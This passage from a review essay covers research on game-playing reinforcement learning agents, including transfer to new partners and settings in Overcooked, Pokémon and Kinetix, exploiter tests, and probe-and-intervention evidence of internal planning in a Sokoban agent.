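Straka and colleagues caution that their measurements do not establish that the head affects the policy's choices. The network's structure is another reason for caution, because the head gathers information for the win estimate in the second-to-last layer, and that information can influence the choice of move only through the last layer. As with the probes of OpenAI Five, the direct test would be to change the head's attention and see whether the army goes elsewhere. Until someone does this, the finding supports only the narrower conclusion that the network combines scattered clues into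 an estimate of something it cannot observe. That ability is part of strategic competence and has nothing to do with speed.

### How much speed and precision help

A half-second turn is short for a person, but the rules limit everyone to one move per turn. Straka and Schmid say that players routinely enter moves in advance, which gives them more than enough time to make decisions. Game records partly support this. In 10,000 ranked games that Straka and colleagues checked, players moved on about 81% of the turns available to them. An agent that moved on every turn would therefore make only about 23% more moves than the average player, a far smaller gap than AlphaStar's bursts of actions could create in StarCraft II.

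However, a person who has queued five moves needs time to notice a change and cancel them, while the agent can choose a new move every turn, in only 32 milliseconds, even on a laptop without a graphics processor. The agent also receives exact numbers for every visible cell and keeps a record of where each enemy army was last visible. Straka and Schmid noticed that the 2025 agent, unlike most people, made useful small moves far from the main fight. It can do this partly because it monitors the whole map at once.

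Human.exe, a hand-written bot that was for years the strongest on the ladder, also acts within the half-second limit and calculates fights and routes exactly. Yet it lost all 13 of its games against the new agent, and its rating during those games never exceeded 77, well below that of the best humans. Quick reactions and exact arithmetic are therefore not enough to reach the top. The new agent must also make better decisions, although some of these may concern how it handles armies in close fights rather than long-range plans. Testing the agent with slower turns or delayed observations would show how much of its lead over people depends on speed, but nobody has done this.

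### No trained exploiter

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports training an opponent specifically to exploit the agent. The agent's results against humans suggest that ordinary strong play does not reliably beat it, but KataGo also had an excellent record against people before researchers trained an attacker that beat it.

The theory does not fill this gap. Researchers at Charles University argue that the training is practically the same as magnetic mirror descent, but that method's convergence proof does not cover neural networks trained this way. Similar training has left weaknesses in another two-player game. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO exploiters learned to win more than half their games against policies from every training method compared.

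Bots from other developers have already overtaken the agent. Charles University notes that it has fallen to second place on the ladder, and *Generals bot competition* (Arnold, 2026) reports that another bot ranked first by September. Like OpenAI's Rerun, a higher-ranked bot may be stronger without exploiting a specific weakness.

An exploiter test should take little compute. The ring attack on KataGo used 14% of KataGo's original training compute. The same share here would be about 94 GPU-hours, or one day on the four GPUs that trained the agent.

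## New partners, teams and rules: tests of transfer

The Generals.io agent played many people it had never trained with, but always one-on-one and under the rules it had trained on. Other researchers have tested agents with new partners, new teams or new levels. These experiments are much smaller than the matches against champions, but they measure transfer more directly because they compare an agent's results under familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

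### How self-play creates private conventions

In a small cooperative card game, exactly one of two cards, left or right, is safe to play, and each is equally likely to be safe. The first player knows which card is safe and says either "red" or "blue". The second player then plays a card, and both players score 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't.

At the start the words mean nothing. But suppose an untrained network happens to say "red" 55% of the time when the left card is safe and 50% of the time when the right card is. After hearing "red", the second player should expect the left card to be safe with probability

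$$\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.50} \approx 52\%.$$

Playing left after "red" is therefore slightly better than guessing. Once the second player does so, the first player gains by saying "red" more often when the left card is safe, and the two soon learn a perfect code. If the first network had happened to lean the other way, they would have learned the opposite code, which works just as well. Two players from separate training runs share a code only half the time, so such pairs average 0.5, no better than guessing.

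Agents invent codes like this in Hanabi, where players give one another hints about their hidden cards. For example, *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a "blue" hint that tells a partner to play the first card from the left. MacQueen and Wright trained agents on a miniature Hanabi 30 times from different random starting points. The runs settled on different conventions, and agents with clashing conventions failed when paired. These agents learned with counterfactual regret minimisation, so the problem comes from an agent practising with a copy of itself and does not depend on neural networks or PPO.

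*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy. The designer specifies which labels are interchangeable, such as the colours in Hanabi, and the algorithm shuffles them for one of the players before each training game. In the small card game, "red" would then reach the second player as "blue" half the time, and no colour code could score more than 0.5.

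Suppose the first player can also point openly at the safe card, at a cost of 0.1 to the shared score. Self-play prefers the colour code, which scores 1, but other-play prefers pointing:

| Players | Average score |
|---|---|
| Self-play agent with its own copy | 1.0 |
| Self-play agents from separate runs | 0.5 |
| Other-play agents from separate runs | 0.9 |
| Other-play agent hearing a self-play agent's colour hints | 0.5 |

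In Hanabi, *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained with other-play tend to hint at the rank of a playable card, and the partner often plays the card without knowing its colour. This is still a convention, but separate training runs are likely to share it. Hu and colleagues reported that their agents played well with other programs and with people.

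The last row of the table shows a drawback of methods like other-play. They avoid specialised conventions and so fail with partners who use them, as *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out. Other-play also needs a list of the interchangeable labels, which is easy to write for card colours but much harder for a kitchen or a battlefield.

### Human partners in Overcooked

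*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) explains why an agent trained only with copies of itself might beat people and still be a bad teammate. In the paper's competitive example, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points against perfect play, and it gets 7 when the human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, the agent picks the branch that gives both players 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but when the human makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

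The competitive half of the argument assumes the agent has found the best play against every reply. KataGo's losses to ring attacks show that a trained network may not have found it. But the cooperative half applies even to an agent that plays perfectly with a copy of itself.

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The passages are narrow, so the cooks have to avoid blocking each other as well as divide the work. In one of the five kitchens, the quickest method is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

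The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split them into two sets, and trained a separate network to imitate the people in each set. They trained a PPO agent with one imitator as its partner and kept the other to stand in for a human partner in the test. They compared this agent with agents that had learned by self-play or in a population of other agents.

The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the test partner they struggled to match even a plain imitator. The partner's mistakes don't fully explain this, because an agent trained with the test partner scored far higher. The agent trained with the other imitator came closer to that score. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people, and that agent's advantage was statistically clear only in some kitchens.

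A planning program that calculated nearly optimal joint plans, assuming its partner would do the same, also did badly with the imitator. So this failure can also occur without model-free learning, when a program plans well but is wrong about how its partner will act.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that successes such as OpenAI Five's good games with human teammates may come from the program's individual skill rather than from coordination. In Dota 2, a strong hero can help a team without anticipating its teammates very well, whereas in one of the Overcooked kitchens, neither cook can serve a soup alone.

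Many later methods trained the agent with a wider range of partners. *Fictitious co-play*, for example, uses a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of learning. But such a population may still lack some human behaviors. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where a human partner wanted to cook only tomato soup. The agent still added onions to the human's tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

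*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on a set of deliberately different conventions and tested it with 25 people. In one ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to score above 3.25, people's average with an expert human partner. The paper attributes this to two things: the agent had found several conventions that people use, and it coped better when a partner departed from them.

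### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept plain self-play and varied the task instead. They began with a grid on which two agents had to stand on different goal squares. Each step subtracted 1 point, and each step the pair spent on separate goals added 3. If the goals never move, self-play agents can learn conventions such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fail with a partner from another training run. When the goals and starting squares change from game to game, a convention tied to one location is useless.

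The researchers tested the agent with new partners on a grid that they had left out of its training. A perfect pair needs three steps to reach the goals and then earns 2 points on each of the other 97 steps, which is

$$\frac{97 \times 2 - 3}{200} = 0.955$$

of the maximum score. The agent averaged 0.931. An agent trained by fictitious co-play handled new partners fairly well on its own grid but failed on similar grids with the goals elsewhere.

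For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, onions, dishes and serving points at random, and often rotates the result. One group of agents learned in these kitchens by self-play. Other groups learned in a single standard kitchen each, using self-play, fictitious co-play or E3T. E3T adds noise to the practice partner and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. All the groups trained for 3 billion steps.

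In 100 new generated kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero every time. In the five standard kitchens, agents trained in varied kitchens did better on average with new artificial partners than the specialists, even though only the specialists had trained there. Agents from separate runs of the same method may score well together because they all learned the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents from different training methods, and the agents trained in varied kitchens still did well.

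They then recruited 80 people, 40 for each of the two hardest standard kitchens. People scored higher with the agents trained in varied kitchens than with the specialists trained by self-play or fictitious co-play, but lower than with E3T. But they rated the agents trained in varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and bumped into them less often. The researchers suggest that an agent that adapts to its partner can score lower when the partner has a poor plan, which would explain why the ratings and scores differ.

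The kitchens in the human test were only partly new. The generator had used their walls during training, so only the arrangement of objects was unfamiliar, and every kitchen had the same recipe and controls. Within those limits, the result contradicts the common view that self-play cannot prepare an agent for new partners.

Training in varied kitchens works somewhat like other-play. Moving the pots and onions makes codes based on location useless, just as shuffling colours does for codes based on colour. Unlike other-play, varying the kitchens doesn't require anyone to list in advance which features an agent might turn into a code.

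### More teams in competitive Pokémon

Training on a larger range of tasks can also make an agent worse at each one. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in the two-against-two form of Pokémon used in official tournaments. Each player brings six Pokémon, chooses four for the battle and has two on the field at a time. Players choose their moves simultaneously, and chance affects the damage. One team may rely on controlling the weather and another on slowing the opponent down, so good play depends heavily on the two teams. The researchers estimate that about $10^{139}$ teams are possible.

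The researchers used PPO to train agents on sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams, choosing opponents by self-play, fictitious play or double oracle. The best agents started from a network that had imitated human games, so their results do not show what model-free learning can achieve from scratch. The researchers took the highest-rated agent for each number of teams and matched the four against one another, using either teams they had all trained with or four teams that none had seen. The table gives each agent's average win rate against the other three. The last column, calculated from the published ratings, gives the agent's lead over a hand-written program when both used the agent's training teams.

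| Training teams | Familiar teams | Unseen teams | Elo lead over hand-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 41% | 147 |
| 3 | 57% | 36% | 151 |
| 10 | 36% | 64% | 141 |
| 30 | 22% | 60% | 103 |

Agents trained on more teams played worse with familiar teams and better with unseen ones. All of the improvement with unseen teams came between 3 and 10 training teams. The agent trained on 10 teams beat the agent trained on 30 by 55% to 45% over 100 games, a difference small enough to be luck.

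The decline with familiar teams may come from less practice with each team rather than from a limit on how many strategies a network can hold. For the same amount of training, an agent with 30 teams gets about a thirtieth as much practice with each as an agent trained with one. The last column suggests a milder loss, since the lead over the hand-written program hardly changed from 1 team to 10. This column is only a rough guide, because each rating came from a separate pool of agents. The best training method also differed across set sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teams.

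Broader training did not produce an agent that was hard to exploit. Angliss and colleagues trained exploiters against all four agents, starting from the imitation network, and after 3 million steps the exploiters won about 100% of their games. In the one-team case, both sides used the same team, so the exploiter's wins cannot be explained by a better team. Because all the exploiters won almost every game, their win rates cannot show whether training on 30 teams made an agent somewhat more robust than training on one. Testing that would require comparing how much training each exploiter needed.

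There is one sign that broader training made the agents' play less idiosyncratic. With a single team, the results ran in a circle:

- Fictitious play from scratch beat fictitious play from imitation 83–17.
- Fictitious play from imitation beat double oracle from scratch 83–17.
- Double oracle from scratch beat fictitious play from scratch 62–38.

With more teams, such circles became less common, and the agents came closer to a simple order of strength.

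Human players faced only the one-team agent. It beat an intermediate player in all five games, won two of five against an advanced player, and won some games against a player who had qualified for the World Championships. Strong players learned to beat it after enough games in a row, as two of ROA-Star's professional opponents had begun to do in StarCraft II.

### Training on many physical tasks

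DeepMind's XLand project, published in 2021 and 2023, tried much broader training. Its agents moved around a simulated three-dimensional world and pursued goals that changed from level to level. They trained on generated levels and then faced levels that people had designed. DeepMind has not released the source code.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a public experiment of the same kind with two-dimensional physics. In every level, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red, by switching motors and thrusters on and off. Since the shapes and joints can form almost any machine, one level may contain a car and another a walking robot or a pinball table.

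They used PPO to train separate policies for small, medium and large levels, each for 5 billion steps on random levels of that size. Many random levels are trivial or impossible, so the program favoured levels that the policy solved about half the time. It picked them with the same formula that AlphaStar used to match struggling exploiters with opponents of similar strength.

The researchers designed 74 test levels by hand and tested each policy on levels of its own size. Without further training, the policy for small levels solved most of its test levels, and the policy for medium levels solved a smaller share. The policy for large levels improved only slowly and unevenly. In a separate test, the researchers fixed the blue shape out of reach overhead and checked whether the medium-level policy moved its machine underneath. The policy did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven machine,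 somewhat less well with a snake, and worse still with 2,000 random machines.

*Fine-tuning*, which continues a policy's training on a single test level, gave stronger results. Matthews and colleagues fine-tuned the medium-level policy separately on each large test level and compared it with new agents trained only on that level. The fine-tuned policy generally learned faster and reached a higher success rate. It learned to control two difficult walking and hopping robots reliably, although it could not solve either level before fine-tuning and the new agents did not learn to do so. It learned more slowly than a new agent on one obstacle course.

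In one level, a car must back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Agents trained from scratch on this level never succeeded in a billion steps. The policy trained on random large levels succeeded about 5% of the time without having seen this one. Those few successes gave it something to learn from, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable. But general training made this kind of difference on only 2 of the 74 levels.

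According to the paper, the training generator could in principle have produced every test level. The policies had never practised on the test levels, but the physics, the goal and the types of parts were the same in training and testing. The policies also had no opponents or partners, so the experiment tests transfer of physical control more than of strategy.

### The sceptical case

In 2026 Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued that success in individual games is weak evidence of general intelligence. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* reports their view that reinforcement learning produces experts in the exact situations they trained on, and that a small change in colours or positions on the screen can make an agent useless. They also argue that these systems learn new games far too slowly. An earlier survey that Togelius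 co-wrote, *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017), similarly noted that AlphaGo could not play even checkers without retraining.

The brittleness claim is well supported for agents trained on one fixed task, such as the Overcooked specialists that scored zero in 100 rearranged kitchens. It is less accurate for agents whose training varied more. OpenAI Five, which trained with random line-ups and items, usually played new versions of Dota well enough for training to continue smoothly.

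Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that one kind of reinforcement learning may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. People usually understand even new mechanics in under ten hours. This comparison understates the gap in learning speed, and it compares finishing a game with understanding how one works. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of Dota, which gives a much better idea of the gap in a complex strategy game.

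People bring prior experience to a new game, though, as Togelius and his colleagues themselves stress. People have spent years handling objects, and most players know other games. It would therefore be fairer to compare them with an agent that has already trained on many other tasks than with one that starts with random parameters. The policies in *Kinetix* had such training, and they often needed much less practice on a new level than an agent starting from scratch.

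The main reply to the sceptics is that brittleness comes from narrow training, and that more varied training widens what a policy can handle. The results from the generated kitchens, the physics levels and Pokémon with unseen teams support this. But on this account somebody still has to supply the variety, and the reply doesn't show that such a policy could handle a kind of change that training never included.

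The sceptics propose testing whether a system can win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no earlier training on them and about as much practice as a person would need. Popular Science quotes them as saying researchers are "nowhere near solving" this. The test measures how fast a system learns, so a program could pass by retraining quickly on each game. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) proposes a condition closer to transfer, which is that an agent should adapt when the rules change during play, without warning, earlier data or a model of the game.

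Other kinds of AI have not clearly done better at transfer. Popular Science reports that Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which combines a game-playing agent with the company's Gemini language model, can play some 3D games it did not train on. But in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), AI systems played the same complex board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience.

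### A general skill or more covered cases

If broad training produces general skill rather than just covering more cases, it should also help agents handle changes to features that stayed fixed during training, or learn unfamiliar tasks faster.

By this standard, the Overcooked experiment with generated kitchens gives the best evidence of a general skill. Jha and colleagues varied only the kitchens during training, yet the agents became better at working with new partners. The improvement may instead come from practice with a wider range of partner behaviour, since even a copy of the agent may hesitate, take a detour or block the way in an unfamiliar kitchen. Comparing how partners behaved in training with and without varied kitchens would help to tell these explanations apart.

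The researchers also trained the agents for another 100 million steps, only about 3% of the original training, in a single kitchen. The agents became better with new partners there but worse in other kitchens.

The car that had to back away from its goal is also evidence of reusable skill. An agent learned nothing from a billion steps on that level itself, but a policy trained on other levels sometimes solved it, so the policy must have carried something over. This is weak evidence about tasks outside the training range, since it happened on so few levels and the generator could have produced all of them. The Pokémon results are harder to interpret because an unseen team can still contain familiar Pokémon and moves, and going from 10 teams to 30 brought no further gain.

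Several other results don't show whether broader training improves transfer. Carroll and colleagues trained each agent for one kitchen, so their study shows that the choice of practice partner matters but doesn't test broader training. Other-play is designed to remove particular conventions. The Pokémon agent that won games against experts had trained with a single team, and Ataraxos achieved its high Hanabi scores with partners that had the same training.

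None of the experiments with broader training changed the basic rules. The soup recipe was the same in every generated kitchen, the battle rules were the same for every Pokémon team, and green always had to touch blue. A stricter test would leave one kind of change out of training entirely, for instance by training agents in thousands of kitchens with one recipe and then testing them on another.

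## Sokoban: whether a model-free agent can learn to plan

A policy that does well in a new kitchen or against a new opponent may be planning ahead, or it may have learned a very large number of good habits. Researchers often can't tell which from results alone, so they have looked inside the networks, most thoroughly in agents that play Sokoban, a single-player puzzle.

In Sokoban, the player must move four boxes onto four target squares on a small walled grid. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Nothing moves until the player does, so fast reactions don't help. The network has about 1.3 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as OpenAI Five, which makes it small enough to examine closely.

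### An agent that benefits from extra computation

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the agent with a model-free actor-critic method, the same general kind that AlphaStar used. The agent gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Its network has three recurrent layers, each of which stores a set of numbers for every square of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move.

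Memorised solutions can't explain the model-free agent's results. After a billion steps of practice on 900,000 levels, it solved 99% of levels it had never seen, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points when levels had seven boxes instead of four. I2A, an agent whose network was designed to simulate future moves, solved 84% of the unseen four-box levels.

Guez and colleagues then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, so that the network processed the same board repeatedly before it could make a bad move. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by about 5 percentage points. An agent that had learned only fixed responses to board positions should not improve with extra time on an unchanged board.

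The agent also gives itself extra time to compute. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) retrained the agent and noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. When they made it stand still for the first six steps, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

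Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour like this, whatever the mechanism behind it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the mechanism in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the evaluation influence its actions.

### Reading the plan

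Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with numbers for every square would also plan square by square. They looked for two concepts:

- the direction in which the agent will next step onto a given square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square

Each has five possible values (the four directions and "never"). For each value $k$, a probe multiplies the 32 numbers $g$ that a layer holds for the square by 32 learned weights $w_k$, and it predicts the value with the highest score $w_k \cdot g$. The probe has only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes trained on the raw board did far worse, which shows that the network had computed something that was not already obvious from its input. The work on OpenAI Five's prediction probes did not include this comparison.

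When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive passes through the network, short chains of arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they meet.

The network also changes planned routes that would not work. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few passes, the network switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the arrows initially led two boxes to the same target, and the network then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network rerouted the box around it. Removing a wall to open a shortcut improved the plan in some levels but left it unchanged in others.

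Bush and colleagues chose these examples, but they also measured the process. While the agent stood still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves with steadily increasing accuracy. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without standing still first. When it was 14 squares long, the agent had to stand still for three steps to solve that many. This would be expected if a route has to grow back along the corridor before it can affect the first move.

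### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the arrows control behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. They added a probe's weights to the numbers for a square:

$$g' = g + w_k, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad w_k \cdot g' = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2.$$

This raises the score for value $k$. If the network uses the same representation to choose its moves, the agent should now act as though $k$ were part of its plan.

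The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. The researchers then marked the squares of the short option as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

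| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so disturbing the short option may explain part of the effect. The box results in layer 3 are least open to this explanation, because random edits almost never worked there. The targeted edits also specified only the beginning of the long option. The agent had to work out the rest, and in the examples shown, the arrows on the other squares changed to match.

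Another set of edits improved the agent's play. These were tested on 200 levels with a corridor that the agent could block. It solved most of them when given extra time, but none without it. Adding a single arrow that pointed into the corridor, or one that moved the box out of the way, let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, although the effect depended on the layer. The edit supplied a conclusion that the network would otherwise have needed more computation to reach.

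### Prediction compared with control

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, using difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones, and trained probes for four concepts. A perfect probe would have a prediction score of 100% in the table. The third column gives the share of edits that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. For the last column, the researchers tried every alternative and counted a success if any worked.

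| Concept | Prediction score | Edits that worked | At least one alternative worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next step | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe predicted the next box quite well, but editing the information it read changed almost nothing. Anyone with only the prediction scores would have concluded that the network uses this information to choose its next box. The box-push edits often failed because the agent tended to resist pushes that would have made the level unsolvable.

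Two differences may explain why the 7.1% for the agent's steps is so far below Bush and colleagues' success rates of above 90%. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent was walking toward the boxes, and the representation of its own path matters mainly when it isn't pushing a box. They also edited many squares at once, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current one.

A successful edit alone doesn't show planning either. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found parts of the network where edits changed the agent's action at least 99% of the time. Those parts hold only the next move, so controlling them isn't evidence of planning. The evidence for planning is that the representation of box pushes both predicts more than 90% of moves 50 steps ahead and, when edited, changes what the agent does.

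### How the network builds a route

The 2025 paper also explains much of the mechanism. The three layers have 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 that store routes. In a "right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box there will go right.

The network's weights extend a route one square at a time in the same direction, and more weakly around corners. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can take its place. Where two directions are active on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. So although the network was not given a model of the game, it has learned part of one, namely where a push moves a box and what blocks it.

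Several experiments support this account. Erasing the information that the 59 route channels carried over from earlier steps cut the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Reversing the negative values at a wall in one level made the network plan a route through the wall. Four more networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and connections.

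This process differs from the search in a chess or Go program, which compares the values of the positions that each line of play leads to. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each competing plan and found none, though they had low confidence in this negative result. The later paper shows that the network usually chooses the first route to connect. Short routes normally connect first, but when the researchers started the network with both routes nearly complete, it chose a 13-square route over a 7-square one. Bush and colleagues call the process search, and it meets their definition of planning, but the network seems to judge mainly whether a route works rather than how good it is.

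### Larger boards and other failures

The final part of the network accepts only boards of the original 10-by-10 size. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple probe, which let the rest of the network play on boards of any size. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger than those in training. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the original area.

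In a simple but long zig-zag level, however, the agent succeeded on every board up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onward, no matter how long it stood still first. The 2025 paper traces such failures to a signal that fades as a route gets longer. According to its appendix, strengthening the relevant weights by 20% let the agent solve the zig-zag level up to 25 by 25 and a different level at 40 by 40. The method of planning carried over to larger boards, but training had made the signal only as strong as small boards required. Strengthening it further could trap the plan in a loop.

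Some failures have nothing to do with size. In one level, the agent kept trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. Moving the agent's starting point by one square can change its plan for no good reason. More time can also hurt. The agent solved one level when it stood still for up to 16 steps, but failed when it stood still for 32 or more.

### What a multiplayer game would require

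These experiments show that model-free training can produce internal planning, so learning without a model does not rule out planning in OpenAI Five or the Generals.io agent. However, the experiments are not evidence that either agent plans, because Sokoban is an unusually favourable case.

In Sokoban, the player sees the whole board, every move has a predictable result, and no opponent interferes, so a plan can be a single fixed route. The network's design also suits the puzzle, since its memory has the shape of the board and its repeated passes let it extend a route square by square. Guez and colleagues found that a simpler recurrent network without this layout did not improve with extra time. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and preliminary results from a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan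 in a generic environment.

The plans also consist of steps and pushes that the network practised in hundreds of thousands of levels under the same rules. Nobody has shown that it could plan with an unfamiliar kind of move, such as pulling a box.

To extend the claim to a game with opponents, researchers would have to find an internal representation that predicts the policy's later actions better than the raw observations do. Changing this representation should make the policy carry out a different plan over many moves, and random changes of the same size should not. Researchers would also need to find where the policy represents the opponent's expected replies. If the policy plans against an opponent, changing an expected reply should make it adjust its own moves. In a game with hidden information, changing its estimate of where something is should make it redirect its forces. Finally, removing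 the representation of later actions should weaken its play more in unfamiliar positions than in routine ones, where habits would be enough.

Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues both cite Erik Jenner and others (2024), who found evidence of look-ahead over a few moves in the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. But that program learned with the help of search, as KataGo did, so this finding does not show what model-free training can produce.

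Several studies examine language models in games, but they address a different question because these models learned from human text first. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in repeated two-player games, probes could read the opponent's type from a model's internal state before the model settled on an action, though the paper describes this evidence as correlational. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a model builds and revises an internal representation of the game as it reasons, but rarely recovers once it has settled on a wrong belief.

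*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) is closer to the Sokoban work because it studies language models trained by reinforcement learning on noughts and crosses. One model wrote a plan several moves long and chose an optimal move, but misdescribed the board in the same text. According to the paper, this suggests that the model was responding to features of its prompt rather than searching through positions.

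The closest 2026 result for a policy trained by self-play against opponents is the attention head in the Generals.io agent that seems to track the enemy general, but this was not tested by intervention when the head was found.
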